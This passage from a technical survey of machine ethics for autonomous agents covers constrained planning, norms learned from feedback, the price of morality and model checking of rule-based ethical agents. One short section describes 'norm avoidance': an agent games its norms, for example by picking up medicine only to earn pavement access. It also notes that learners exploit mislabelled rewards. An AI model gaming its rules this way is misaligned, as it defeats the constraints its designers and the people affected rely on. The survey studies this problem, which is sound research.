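2. For each action $a$ in state $s$, calculate $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}$, the chance of satisfying the formula after taking $a$ once and then following the current policy.
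3. Keep the actions for which $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. If the formula can't be satisfied from $s$ at all, keep every action.
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest expected reward, if this improves the policy.
5. Stop after a full pass with no switches.

The algorithm converges because every switch raises the value, so it never returns to an earlier policy, and the number of policies is finite. The result is only a local optimum, since making two switches together might still raise the value when no single switch does.

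In a test problem with four states, the algorithm found the best policy, worth 71.05. In a six-state grid, where it had to reach a certain square with probability at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best was worth 78.71. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random. On a harder requirement, to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the modified algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs at its most successful setting. They knew the best values only because they had checked every policy, which is impossible in larger problems.

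The proof that the policy always meets the threshold also has a gap. Step 2 uses probabilities for the old policy, and a switch can change them. Suppose the courier must get back to the depot with probability at least 0.9. Its policy takes it from First Street to Second Street and then to the depot, so it is certain to arrive from either street. On Second Street, turning back to First Street passes the test, because $x_s$ is 1 on First Street. If the courier earns reward on the streets but not at the depot, the algorithm switches, and the courier then drives back and forth between the streets forever. Recalculating the probability for the new policy before accepting it would prevent this.

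### Learning the norms from corrections

In all of these methods, someone has to write the norms in advance. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), the agent instead learns them from feedback on particular cases. The agent is a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people in the water, who will drown unless it rescues them.

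At first the robot ignores a drowning person. A *moral judge*, such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule that it has a duty to rescue anyone in the water. Later feedback can teach it which duty takes priority when two conflict. Different components then carry out the duties. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and a neural network can learn how to perform a rescue.

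Dargasz built a prototype, tested it in simulated bridge worlds and compared it with an agent trained by ethical embedding. She reports that the prototype learned to reason from the feedback and that its behaviour matched the obligations it inferred. However, the judge in these tests was a rule-based program. The results therefore suggest that the prototype can recover rules someone has already written, but they don't show whether it could learn from people who disagree or change their minds.

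A learned priority also does not depend on how many people an action harms or saves. Dargasz suggests that if a robot ranks rescue first and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, its reasoning is arguably sound. But the same ranking would let it push five people into the river to reach one who is drowning. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework.

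### Arguments between stakeholders

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a program that decides whether a norm applies by combining arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each stakeholder has a model that turns facts into arguments, and arguments can attack one another. Suppose a norm tells the courier robot to keep off the pavement. "The road is closed" attacks the norm, and "the pavement is crowded" attacks that exception. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats with the arguments that remain. If the road is closed and the pavement is crowded, the norm applies, and a robot on the pavement gets a violation score of −1. If the road is closed but the pavement is empty, the exception holds and the score is 0.

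When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If it doesn't, for example because the top stakeholder holds both arguments, the program treats the norm as not in force. The robot is then free to do whatever suits its task, which is a risky default for a serious norm.

The learner estimates future norm violations separately from future reward. It picks the best action for the task from those whose expected violations are within a threshold. Designers still have to supply the norms, but a second program extracts exceptions to them from records of behaviour.

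Alcaraz also identifies a problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms. For example, if only couriers carrying medicine may use the pavement, a robot could learn to pick up medicine just to use the pavement. Neufeld and colleagues suspected similar behaviour in Pac-Man.

Alcaraz calls the system an end-to-end pipeline but tested its parts separately. He tested the learner on driving a simulated taxi, the program that finds exceptions on classifying standard tabular datasets, and the remedies for norm avoidance on small MDPs. These tests can't show how a wrongly extracted exception would affect the taxi. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

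### When the labels are wrong

All these methods depend on labels that connect the robot's situation to the words in its norms, such as "person", "scared" or "hazard". Neufeld and colleagues found an example in the vegetarian game. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the supervisor permitted it. The game then made the ghost scared before working out the collision, and Pac-Man ate it.

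A wrong label in a filter usually causes isolated errors. A shield or supervisor that doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair may let the courier pass too close to them, and one that mistakes a lamp post for a person may stop the courier for no reason. If a "hazard" label is missing, Makarova and Abbas's algorithm calculates the probability of avoiding the wrong set of squares.

The same mistake can do more damage in a reward, because the learner adapts to it. If the courier's sensor fails to detect people on its left, a restraining bolt never penalizes those near misses, and the robot may learn that keeping people on its left is the fastest way through a crowd. Alcaraz's learner has the same weakness, and it also has an incentive to seek out situations that the labels wrongly treat as exceptions.

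Feedback can correct a missing rule but not a missing label. If Dargasz's robot can't detect that someone is in the water, the judge's corrections can't teach it when to attempt a rescue. Engineers therefore need to measure harm independently of the labels, as Neufeld and colleagues did by counting the ghosts that Pac-Man ate.

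## Measuring what a moral constraint costs

A robot that obeys its norms usually gets less of its task done. Svegliato and colleagues call this loss the *price of morality* and define it as

$$\psi = \max_{s \in S} \big|\, V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \,\big|,$$

where $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy that passes the moral test and $\pi^*$ is the best policy without a test. In words, work out how much task value the robot would lose if it started in each state, then take the largest loss.

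The courier makes its only choice at the depot, so the loss there is its price of morality:

| Limit on average violations | Best permitted behaviour | Task value | Price | Price as a share of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | route C | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | route B | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | routes A and B, half the time each | 9 | 1 | 10% |

### How one state can set the price

Suppose roadworks trap the courier robot in a side street on one delivery in a million, and the quick way out crosses a school playground. If a separate rule forbids the playground, the robot has to wait until evening and loses 100 units of task value. With a violation limit of 0.1, its expected loss when it leaves the depot is still only 2.0001, because the side street adds 100 × 0.000001, but its price of morality is 100.

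Nashed and colleagues considered the mean, median and sum of the losses but kept the maximum because it is conservative and because an average could hide a few badly affected states. This is a good reason if the developer is looking for problems. A home-care robot, for example, might serve most clients as well as before but become nearly useless to one. An unweighted average over states would also count the side street as heavily as the depot, and would change if the modeller divided one street into ten states.

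However, an operator who wants to know how much a fleet will lose needs the gap at the start, which weights every later loss by its probability. The start gap is also easier to calculate than the maximum gap. The constrained planner's linear program doesn't choose actions in states the robot never reaches, so the value of the best permitted policy there depends on whatever action the software fills in. In the driving model, an invalid action takes infinitely long, so a single invalid default could make the maximum gap infinite.

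In the lane-merging tests by Nashed and colleagues, the maximum also failed to reflect real improvements. As the tolerance of the utilitarian test rose, the car's policy changed and did better at its task, but the price stayed the same because the change didn't help where the constraint hurt most. The Golden Rule and utilitarianism sometimes produced different policies with the same price because the same action set the maximum for both. The start gap can't show which policy is more ethical either, but it reflects any improvement the robot can expect to benefit from.

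Expressing the loss in task value as a percentage makes it easier to compare across tasks, since multiplying every task value by ten leaves the percentage unchanged. Adding a constant does change it. If the courier also earned 90 for completing any delivery, a loss of 2 would fall from 20% to 2%, although the robot would face the same choice. It is therefore better to report both the absolute loss and the percentage, as Svegliato and colleagues did for their library robot. Their figures, 12.7 and 15.2%, imply an unconstrained value of about 84.

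### What the driving rules cost

For the self-driving car, Svegliato and colleagues reported the value lost to the moral constraint as a percentage of the unconstrained policy's value. They don't specify the state at which they compared the two policies. Because the task reward counts only time, we can read the figures roughly as extra journey time.

| Encoding | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
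|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden states | hazardous | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplars | cautious | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplars | cautious and proactive | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

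These prices depend heavily on the baseline. The unconstrained car drives 10 miles per hour over the speed limit everywhere, and forbidding hazardous states only stops it from speeding, which accounts for about 70% of the price of the wider forbidden set. Compared with a car that keeps to the limit, slowing down for heavy pedestrian traffic adds only about 6% on each task. A manufacturer could make the price of the same rule look high or low by choosing which car to compare it with.

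The increase in journey time also depends on the map. The detours that the proactive exemplars require add only 2.36 percentage points to it in the third task but 72.08 in the second, where the journey takes nearly twice as long as it would without any moral test.

Svegliato and colleagues say that the loss in task value rises with more moral trajectories, but under their own formula it should fall. The formula permits an action if any exemplar took it in the same state, so extra trajectories can only widen the car's choice. The published figures fit a stricter rule, under which the car must be cautious and proactive at the same time.

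The wider forbidden set and the cautious exemplars lower the best achievable task reward by the same amount, but the two encodings may still permit different policies, because the loss depends only on the best policy each one permits. If the task reward also counted fuel, driving slowly in light traffic might earn more. The exemplars rule this out, so they would then lower the reward by more than the forbidden set does.

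The encodings also have opposite defaults. The forbidden-state test permits anything the developer didn't list, while the exemplar test permits only what an exemplar has done. If the city opened a new shortcut, the first car could use it immediately, but the second would have to wait until an exemplar had driven it. So the two theories as encoded differ in the way a list of banned items differs from a list of approved ones, which has little to do with God or virtue. These three journeys don't show that difference.

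In the duty results, raising the tolerance brings diminishing returns. With a tolerance of zero, the car could neglect neither duty, so it would behave exactly as it does with the cautious exemplars, with a loss of 21.13% on the first task. Raising the tolerance to 3 reduces that loss by 5.06 percentage points, going from 3 to 6 by another 4.11, and going from 6 to 9 by another 4.05. The other two tasks follow the same pattern. We should expect this from a planner that uses its first units of tolerance where they save the most time.

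### The value of allowing one more violation

The *shadow price* of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable task value rises as the limit loosens. We can derive it for the courier from the mixtures that solve its linear program.

At a limit $L$ between 0 and 0.1, the robot mixes routes C and B. Taking B with probability $10L$ uses up the limit exactly, and each delivery by B gains 3 units over C. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the robot mixes B and A. It takes A with probability $(L - 0.1)/0.4$, and gains 2 units each time. Its best value is therefore

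$$V(L) = \begin{cases} 5 + 30L & \text{if } 0 \le L \le 0.1 \\ 8 + 5(L - 0.1) & \text{if } 0.1 \le L \le 0.5 \\ 10 & \text{if } L \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The shadow price is 30 per expected violation when the limit is below 0.1, 5 when it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and zero above 0.5, where further violations don't help the robot with its task. At exactly 0.1, the price depends on which way the limit moves. Tightening it lowers the achievable task value by 30 per expected violation avoided, while loosening it adds only 5 per expected violation allowed.

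These are also the ethical weights at which a robot with a blended reward changes route. It switches from A to B at a weight of 5 and from B to C at 30. To see why they match, let $v_i$ be the task value of route $i$ and $c_i$ its expected violations, and pick any weight $\lambda \ge 0$. A mixture within the limit can't be worth more than

$$\max_i \,(v_i - \lambda c_i) + \lambda L.$$

The first term is the highest reward any route can earn after $\lambda$ is subtracted for each violation. The second adds back the penalty for the whole allowance, which is at least as large as the penalty subtracted from any permitted mixture. Every weight therefore gives an upper bound on $V(L)$, and by linear programming duality the lowest of these bounds equals $V(L)$.

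At a limit of 0.05, weights of 20, 30 and 40 give bounds of 7, 6.5 and 7. The true value is 5 + 30 × 0.05 = 6.5, so the bound is exact at a weight of 30. The bound can be exact for a mixture of B and C only if the two routes tie for the maximum after the penalty. A robot with a blended reward switches between two routes at the weight where they tie.

So a violation limit still implies an exchange rate between deliveries and violations, although avoiding such a rate was one reason for keeping ethics out of the reward. The engineer chooses only the limit, and standard solvers return the implied rate along with the policy. This seems to me the constrained planner's real advantage on this point, since people can inspect the rate and object to it.

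A single prohibition has a shadow price as well. If $V$ is the best value while action $a$ is forbidden in state $s$, then allowing the action would gain

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') - V(s)$$

for each use, at least for the first small amount of use, and nothing if this number is negative. With routes A and B both forbidden, the courier would gain 5 from each delivery by A and 3 from each by B. An engineer with hundreds of forbidden states could use these numbers to find the few that account for most of the cost.

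An operator can also use shadow prices to find ways to rearrange risk. Suppose it runs couriers in two towns with the same three routes, and sets a limit of 0.05 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The shadow prices are 30 and 5, and the total value of one delivery in each town is 6.5 + 9 = 15.5. Limits of 0.1 and 0.25 would allow the same total number of violations but raise the value to 8 + 8.75 = 16.75. An economist would call the original limits inefficient. But the new limits double the risk to pedestrians in the first town, who may not accept that greater safety in the second town makes up for it.

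### The price of fairness

Operations researchers had measured a similar loss before anyone applied the idea to moral tests. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), study a central decision maker who divides resources among several self-interested parties. They define the price of fairness as the relative loss of efficiency under a fair allocation:

$$\frac{\text{highest total utility} - \text{total utility of the fair allocation}}{\text{highest total utility}}$$

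Suppose the courier operator has ten robot-hours a day to divide between a flat town centre, where a robot delivers four parcels an hour, and a hilly suburb, where it delivers one. If each parcel is worth the same to its recipient, the efficient plan sends every robot to the centre and delivers 40 parcels. *Max-min* fairness, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, gives the centre two hours and the suburb eight. Each gets eight parcels, for a total of 16, so the price of fairness is (40 − 16) / 40 = 60%. *Proportional* fairness maximises the product of the two districts' benefits. It gives each district five hours, for a total of 25 parcels and a price of 37.5%.

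The price of fairness and the price of morality have the same form but measure different losses. The price of fairness is a loss in the sum of everyone's utilities, including those of the people who gain from fairness. If it is 60%, the parties as a group receive 60% less, and a utilitarian would count that as a moral objection. The price of morality is a loss of task value only. When the courier gives up 2 units of task value to avoid 0.4 violations per delivery, that figure leaves out what the pedestrians gain.

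In lane merging, the price of morality can count an overall benefit as a loss. The car's task reward loses 1 for every time step until it has merged. If the car waits one extra step to let two others in, and this saves each of them a step, its own task value falls even though the three cars together lose less time. The price of morality would include the step the car lost but not the two steps the others saved.

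### Reading a low price

An overall percentage also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the driving results, the losses fall on passengers, and the same 20% might mean a slightly later lunch for one person and a missed dialysis appointment for another. A courier company might pass its losses on to customers by ending deliveries to streets where the permitted route is slow. An engineer would have to calculate the loss for each group separately, much as Nashed and colleagues represent welfare with a separate value function for each member of the moral community.

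A small loss in task performance can mean that the encoding is lax. At an average limit of 0.5, the courier robot loses nothing because the limit permits everything it would do without the constraint. In the driving table, the duties encoding with a tolerance of 9 has the smallest loss on all three tasks because the car uses the tolerance to drive too fast. But the loss is also small under a strict rule if the agent has little reason to break it. Forbidding long-range attacks could have lowered the Craftax agents' score very little, since even the unconstrained agent hardly ever made them, whereas nearly eliminating the killing of harmless animals lowered the score by about 16%.

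Reporting the remaining violations alongside the loss in task performance distinguishes these cases. A courier with a loss of 2 and 0.1 violations has a decent alternative to its preferred route, while one with a loss of 0 and 0.5 violations has a rule that has no effect. Someone still has to check that the violations are the right ones to count, because a ban on left turns could greatly reduce task performance and never be violated, yet protect nobody.

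### Should the price affect the choice of constraint?

How much an absolute prohibition reduces task performance should not affect whether it is kept. If a courier may never drive at people to clear its path, the minutes it would save by doing so are not a reason to reconsider the rule. Someone who drops the rule after learning how much time it adds had been treating it as a strong preference.

Numerical limits are different because no moral theory implies that a courier may average 0.1 violations rather than 0.05. Whoever sets the number has to weigh safety against deliveries, much as governments weigh it against journey times when they set speed limits. The shadow price is more useful for that decision than the total. The courier loses an average of 10 units per violation by eliminating all of route A's violations, but 30 per violation by eliminating the last 0.1. *On the Efficiency-Fairness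 Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) treats efficiency and fairness together as considerations in designing the "right" objective for resource allocation, so there the efficiency lost to fairness openly helps to determine what the decision maker pursues.

It is riskier to choose between moral theories by how little each one reduces task performance. Nashed and colleagues regard the major theories as equally plausible in advance, each with serious counterexamples. A manufacturer who took this literally might see no harm in adopting the theory with the smallest performance loss, which in the driving table would be the duties encoding with the largest tolerance. The car would then pass crowds at normal speed because the manufacturer had chosen a theory that kept journeys short. Svegliato and colleagues warn developers against selecting systems because they are easy to implement,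 and the same warning should apply to selecting them because they reduce performance least. One safeguard is to settle the duties and their penalties before anyone calculates the performance loss.

A large loss of value can still be a reason not to deploy a machine. Nashed and colleagues point out that the utilitarian test puts no bound on this loss, so the policy it selects may be unsuitable for use. For example, a car that always let others merge might never get through. A large loss may also be a reason to change the machine's surroundings instead of the rule. With a violation limit of zero, the courier loses half its value because route B passes too close to pedestrians. If the town built a crossing that eliminated those near misses, the courier could take route B under the same limit, and the loss would fall from 5 to 2.

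## Proving that a rule-based agent follows its ethical rules

For most trained policies, an engineer can only run tests and estimate how often the policy breaks an ethical rule. If the agent is a symbolic program with explicit rules, the engineer can use *model checking*, in which software explores every possible run of a model. The software either confirms that a stated property holds in every run or returns a run in which it fails.

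### Choosing the least unethical plan

The programmer of a BDI agent writes plans with three parts. The *trigger* is usually a new goal or belief, the *guard* is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the *body* is a list of steps. When a trigger occurs, the agent chooses among the plans whose guards are true. For example, a courier robot's plan to follow route A might have the goal of delivering a parcel as its trigger and the belief that route A is open as its guard.

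Dennis and colleagues added ethics to this cycle in Ethan, a BDI language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical because engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. The agent compares plans ethically only when the ordinary ones run out:

1. The agent finds that it has no untried plan for its goal.
2. It sends the goal and the relevant ethical concerns to an external planner.
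3. The planner returns new plans and labels each one with the concerns it might violate.
4. The agent picks the most ethical of these plans.

Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means violating it is worse. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If the worst violations have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and it considers lesser concerns only to break a remaining tie.

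In one case, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

| Route | Concerns at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), airport worker (3) |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) |

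The agent turns left. If it had simply counted violations, it would have gone straight on, which puts only one concern at risk.

With the ranking, an engineer doesn't have to decide how many damaged lights are as bad as one injured person, but the ranking doesn't account for the probability or degree of each violation. On both route A and route B, the courier might pass too close to someone. If route C is closed, A and B count as equally unethical, although A averages five times as many violations. The engineer could fix this by splitting the concern in two and ranking frequent near misses above rare ones, but would then have to decide how often near misses must happen to count as frequent.

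### Checking every possible run

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe model checking of an agent as a kind of exhaustive testing. The engineer first lists every piece of information that could reach the agent from outside, and writes the property in a temporal logic with extra operators for beliefs and goals. The model checker then takes over:

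1. It runs the agent's program. Whenever the agent looks at its surroundings, the checker supplies one possible combination of inputs.
2. When the run ends or reaches a state that the checker has already explored, the checker goes back to the last set of inputs and tries another.
3. It stops when it has tried every combination, or when it finds a run that breaks the property.

Suppose the courier's inputs are whether each of its three routes is open, and the property is

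$$\square\,\big(\text{take A or B} \rightarrow \mathrm{Bel}(\text{C is closed})\big).$$

The square means "always" and Bel means "the agent believes". In four of the eight combinations of inputs, route C is open and the robot takes it. In three, C is closed but A or B is open, so the robot takes one of those. In the last, every route is closed and the robot stays in the depot. The property holds in all eight cases. A second property, that the robot eventually takes some route, fails in the last case, and the checker would return that case as a counterexample.

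Dennis and colleagues use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that, for an agent written in the BDI language Gwendolen, AJPF checks the same code that runs on the machine. The check takes place before the machine operates, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

### What the aircraft proofs established

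Dennis and colleagues proved that their aircraft agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. They also proved that if every available plan violates some principle, the agent chooses the least unethical one.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a further case from the 2016 version of this work, which they wrote with Slavkovik and Webster. An ethical policy there consists of a finite set of principles and a *total* order on them, so the designer has to say which of any two violations is worse or declare them equal. In this case harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft has to make an emergency landing and may have up to four options:

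- an empty field, which violates nothing;
- an empty public road, which risks damage to property;
- a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property;
- a field with people in it.

The model checker tried every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. The policy doesn't distinguish the road from the field with power lines, because landing on either risks damage to property. But landing under the power lines could also damage objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft, so most people would presumably want the agent to prefer the road.

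Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property. The first concerns the implementation, for example, that the agent always picks the best plan according to its policy. The second concerns whether the policy itself is right, which is tested on scenarios with an agreed answer, such as the emergency landing.

The printed program for the brake failure shows why engineers need both proofs and scenario tests. It ranks damage to the aircraft itself as 4 and hitting the manned aircraft as 1, which reverses the order in the text. An agent that combined these ranks with the rule in the text would go straight on. This is probably only an error in the printed version, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But a proof that the agent follows its policy would succeed even with the wrong ranks, which a scenario test would expose immediately.

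### An ethical layer on physical robots

Bremner and colleagues verified an ethical layer that they had also tried on real robots. They put two small humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two objects and designated one object as dangerous. One robot stood in for a human and walked towards an object. The other ran the ethical layer, which used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test set of ethical rules. In order of priority, the laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey orders and protect itself.

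About once a second, the layer simulated the tasks that the robot's controller proposed. If all of them left the "human" too close to danger, a planning module added three points at which the robot could step into the human's path. The layer compared the tasks first on the human's safety, then on obedience, and finally on the robot's own safety. An earlier version had combined such measures into a single score, which made its decisions harder to understand and verify.

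When the "human" walked towards the dangerous object, the robot intercepted it, even when the robot had been ordered to go to that object. Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration for each setting and describe it as representative of several. The robot predicted travel times inaccurately, so in some trials it approached from the side instead of waiting in the path, but the "human" still stopped.

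They then verified three properties of the module that picks the task, here for any two tasks X and Y:

- If the robot chooses X, then Y is not safer for the human.
- If the robot chooses X although Y would obey the order better, then X is safer for the human.
- If the robot chooses X although Y is safer for the robot, then X is safer for the human or obeys the order better.

| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about the inputs | States explored | Time per property |
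|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none | not finished | stopped after a week |
| 3 | comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Two of the three formulas in the published article don't match these descriptions. The first reverses the tasks, so it forbids the robot from choosing the task that is safer for the human. A model checker would have rejected it, which suggests that the error is only in the printed version. The third swaps the human's danger with the robot's. This mistake is harder to detect because the formula applies only when the robot picks a task that is worse for the human, which never happens, so it would pass without testing the third law. Engineers therefore have to check the formulas as carefully as the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating them into ordinary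 language so that stakeholders can check them too.

All three properties also hold for a robot that never chooses anything, so Bremner and colleagues tested whether the robot eventually picks one of its three tasks. When they made no assumptions about the inputs, the checker quickly found a counterexample.

### State explosion and abstraction

The number of runs to check grows very fast with the number of inputs, a problem known as *state explosion*. For each pair of tasks, the robot's module uses three comparisons with three possible results (X is better, Y is better or neither) and two comparisons with two possible results, which gives $3^3 \times 2^2 = 108$ combinations. Another input, whether the human is close to danger, doubles the total. Two tasks therefore allow $2 \times 108 = 216$ combinations of inputs, and three tasks, which make three pairs, allow $2 \times 108^3$, or about 2.5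 million.

*Abstraction* reduces the search by leaving out detail that doesn't affect the decision. The checker could never try every possible distance between the human and the danger, but the module's decision depends only on which task leaves the human further away. Bremner and colleagues therefore gave the checker the results of comparisons instead of distances.

Bremner and colleagues' first abstraction also allowed circular comparisons, which real distances can't produce. The checker could report that the first task was safer than the second, the second safer than the third, and the third safer than the first. No task was then best, so the robot chose none and the last property failed. Once they required consistent comparisons, at most about 494,000 combinations remained, and they proved the property in about three days.

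A model that allows more runs than can really occur is a cautious choice for proving that something never happens, because whatever holds in every run of the model also holds in every real one. Some counterexamples will be false alarms, though, since they describe runs that can't occur. Each added assumption about the world removes some false alarms and shortens the search, but the proof then depends on that assumption. Bremner and colleagues support their assumptions with informal proofs from basic facts about distance. They also describe a method for turning the assumptions into a monitor that checks them while the deployed system runs and can react if one fails.

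The proof also covers only three tasks, while in the rescue experiments the layer chose among five (three interception points and two objects). Bremner and colleagues say that three are enough because the planning module adds three. Without assumptions, five tasks would allow about $4 \times 10^{20}$ combinations. A short argument by hand could probably extend the result to five tasks, since each of the three main properties compares only two, but the model checker didn't verify that case.

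The checker also worked on a Java model of the module, which the researchers generated automatically from the robot's Python code. An error in that translation could mean that the proof holds for the model but not for the robot. Gwendolen agents avoid this risk, but they must be written in a programming language that few roboticists know.

### When the ethical rules change with context

An agent may need different ethical rules in different contexts. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) attach a logical guard to each part of the agent's ethics that depends on context. When the guard becomes true, the agent updates its rules or its model of the situation. A courier agent might have the guard "near a school during school hours". When that guard becomes true, keeping a distance from people takes priority over arriving on time. Model checking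 can then verify that the rules for every context respect the most important values of the people affected, for example that the rules never rank delivering the parcel above a pedestrian's safety.

Their system, Juno, can use several ethical theories, including the doctrine of double effect. Dennis and Fisher later described a smart home that they had modelled in Juno and tried to verify. The home should evacuate its occupants whenever there is a fire, but at night they can't find their way out unless it turns on the lights. The modellers gave turning on the lights a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10.

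The home would not evacuate at night because the model counted having the lights on as a small harm and a means to the escape. The program applied the doctrine correctly, and the model looked reasonable to the experts who wrote it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that stakeholders can't guarantee correct behaviour by approving values in advance, because people often miss what those values logically imply.

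The researchers couldn't agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect and allow the home to evacuate. This is sensible here, but an engineer could use the same technique to excuse a real harm, as in the problem of closeness. A check that the home always evacuates would pass after such a change, but passing wouldn't show whether the change was a legitimate correction or an excuse.

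### What such a proof covers

A successful check shows that the agent makes the right choice given its beliefs, rules and list of plans. It verifies what the agent "tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the system does (Fisher, 2015).

If the agent's beliefs are wrong, the proof still holds but people may get hurt. Suppose the courier never chooses to pass close to anyone it believes is there. It meets 20 people on each delivery, and its sensor fails to detect one person in a thousand. If these detection failures are independent and each one leads to a near miss, the chance of at least one near miss per delivery is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. In fog or a dense crowd, the sensor might fail to detect many people at once.

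Another gap is that the proof covers only the plans the planner proposes. After the brake failure, a fourth manoeuvre might harm nothing. If the planner doesn't propose it, the agent still turns left, and the proof that it chose the least unethical available plan remains correct. The planner could also attach the wrong labels, for example by failing to notice the airport worker. Bremner and colleagues' planning module reduces the first problem by generating options of its own, but they admit that their method of generating them would not generalise well.

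The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is morally right. An agent that ranked runway lights above people could pass every check of its implementation. Scenario tests help only where people agree on the answer, which they often don't in a real dilemma. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposal by Anderson and colleagues for an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This gives the designer an outside standard, though the result depends on the ethicist chosen.

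Finally, the agent may choose the right action but the machine may fail to carry it out. For example, an aircraft steered left to avoid the airport worker could skid to the right.

### Adding probabilities

*Probabilistic* model checking can account for some of these failures. It calculates how likely a property is to hold in a model with known probabilities, such as an MDP. Once an engineer fixes a policy $\pi$, the probability $x_s$ of a violation starting from state $s$ satisfies

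$$x_s = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, x_{s'},$$

with $x_s = 1$ in states where a violation has happened and $x_s = 0$ in states from which none can happen. This gives one linear equation for each remaining state. The method doesn't depend on how the policy came about, so it also works for a learned policy, provided that the engineer has a model of its surroundings small enough to solve and that training has stopped.

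The results of probabilistic verification are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model. In 2015, Dennis and colleagues checked a consequence engine on a five-by-five grid and exported the result to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Bremner and colleagues report that the probabilities from PRISM were very different from those in experiments with the robots. They partly blame the difficulty of extracting an accurate model from Python code that was closely tied to the rest of the robot's software, which is why they later put the ethical reasoning in a separate module.

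*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a shift from checking finished systems to generating policies that meet a specification from the start, often with several objectives at once. A constrained planner does something similar. The survey also covers a framework that includes deep-learning perception, so the model can account for perception errors.

According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao used a logic of duties and time to check systems that predict reoffending and loan repayment. Ghosh and Smith classify an agent's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse how the agent behaves as its surroundings change. Their case study is an unmanned aircraft. *Formal Raising* proposes repeating ethical verification throughout an AI system's development instead of leaving it to the end.

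### Can rules cope with complex domains?

A common objection is that no one can write enough rules for the real world. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe a care robot by Anderson and colleagues that had only six possible actions and eight ethical features to consider, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Its rule for comparing two actions still divided the possibilities into 13 regions. Bremner and colleagues needed three days of computing for three tasks, which suggests that checking the rules is no easier than writing them.

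The usual reply is that the rules need to cover only part of what the machine does. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that a symbolic agent take the high-level decisions, so that engineers can verify them. Path planning, image recognition and motor control can then use whatever methods work best. Dennis and Fisher propose a similar design, in which several specialised programs gather evidence about safety, privacy and so on, and a small "arbiter" applies the ethical rules. Engineers can verify the arbiter separately from those programs.

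This works well for machines that make a few distinct choices, such as where to land, but less well when ethical behaviour depends on the fine details of movement. A car passing a cyclist has a continuous range of possible speeds and distances rather than a short list of labelled plans. An engineer could divide that range into a few options, but a learned controller would still determine how the car carries out the option it receives.

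The reply also depends on the other components supplying accurate labels, and the case studies provide little evidence that they can. Dennis and colleagues wrote the aircraft planners' answers by hand for each scenario. Bremner and colleagues' robots got their position data from four cameras that tracked reflective markers, and the researchers decided in advance which object was dangerous. Arkin's ethical governor for military robots, an early example of the same design, also relied on accurate target identification.
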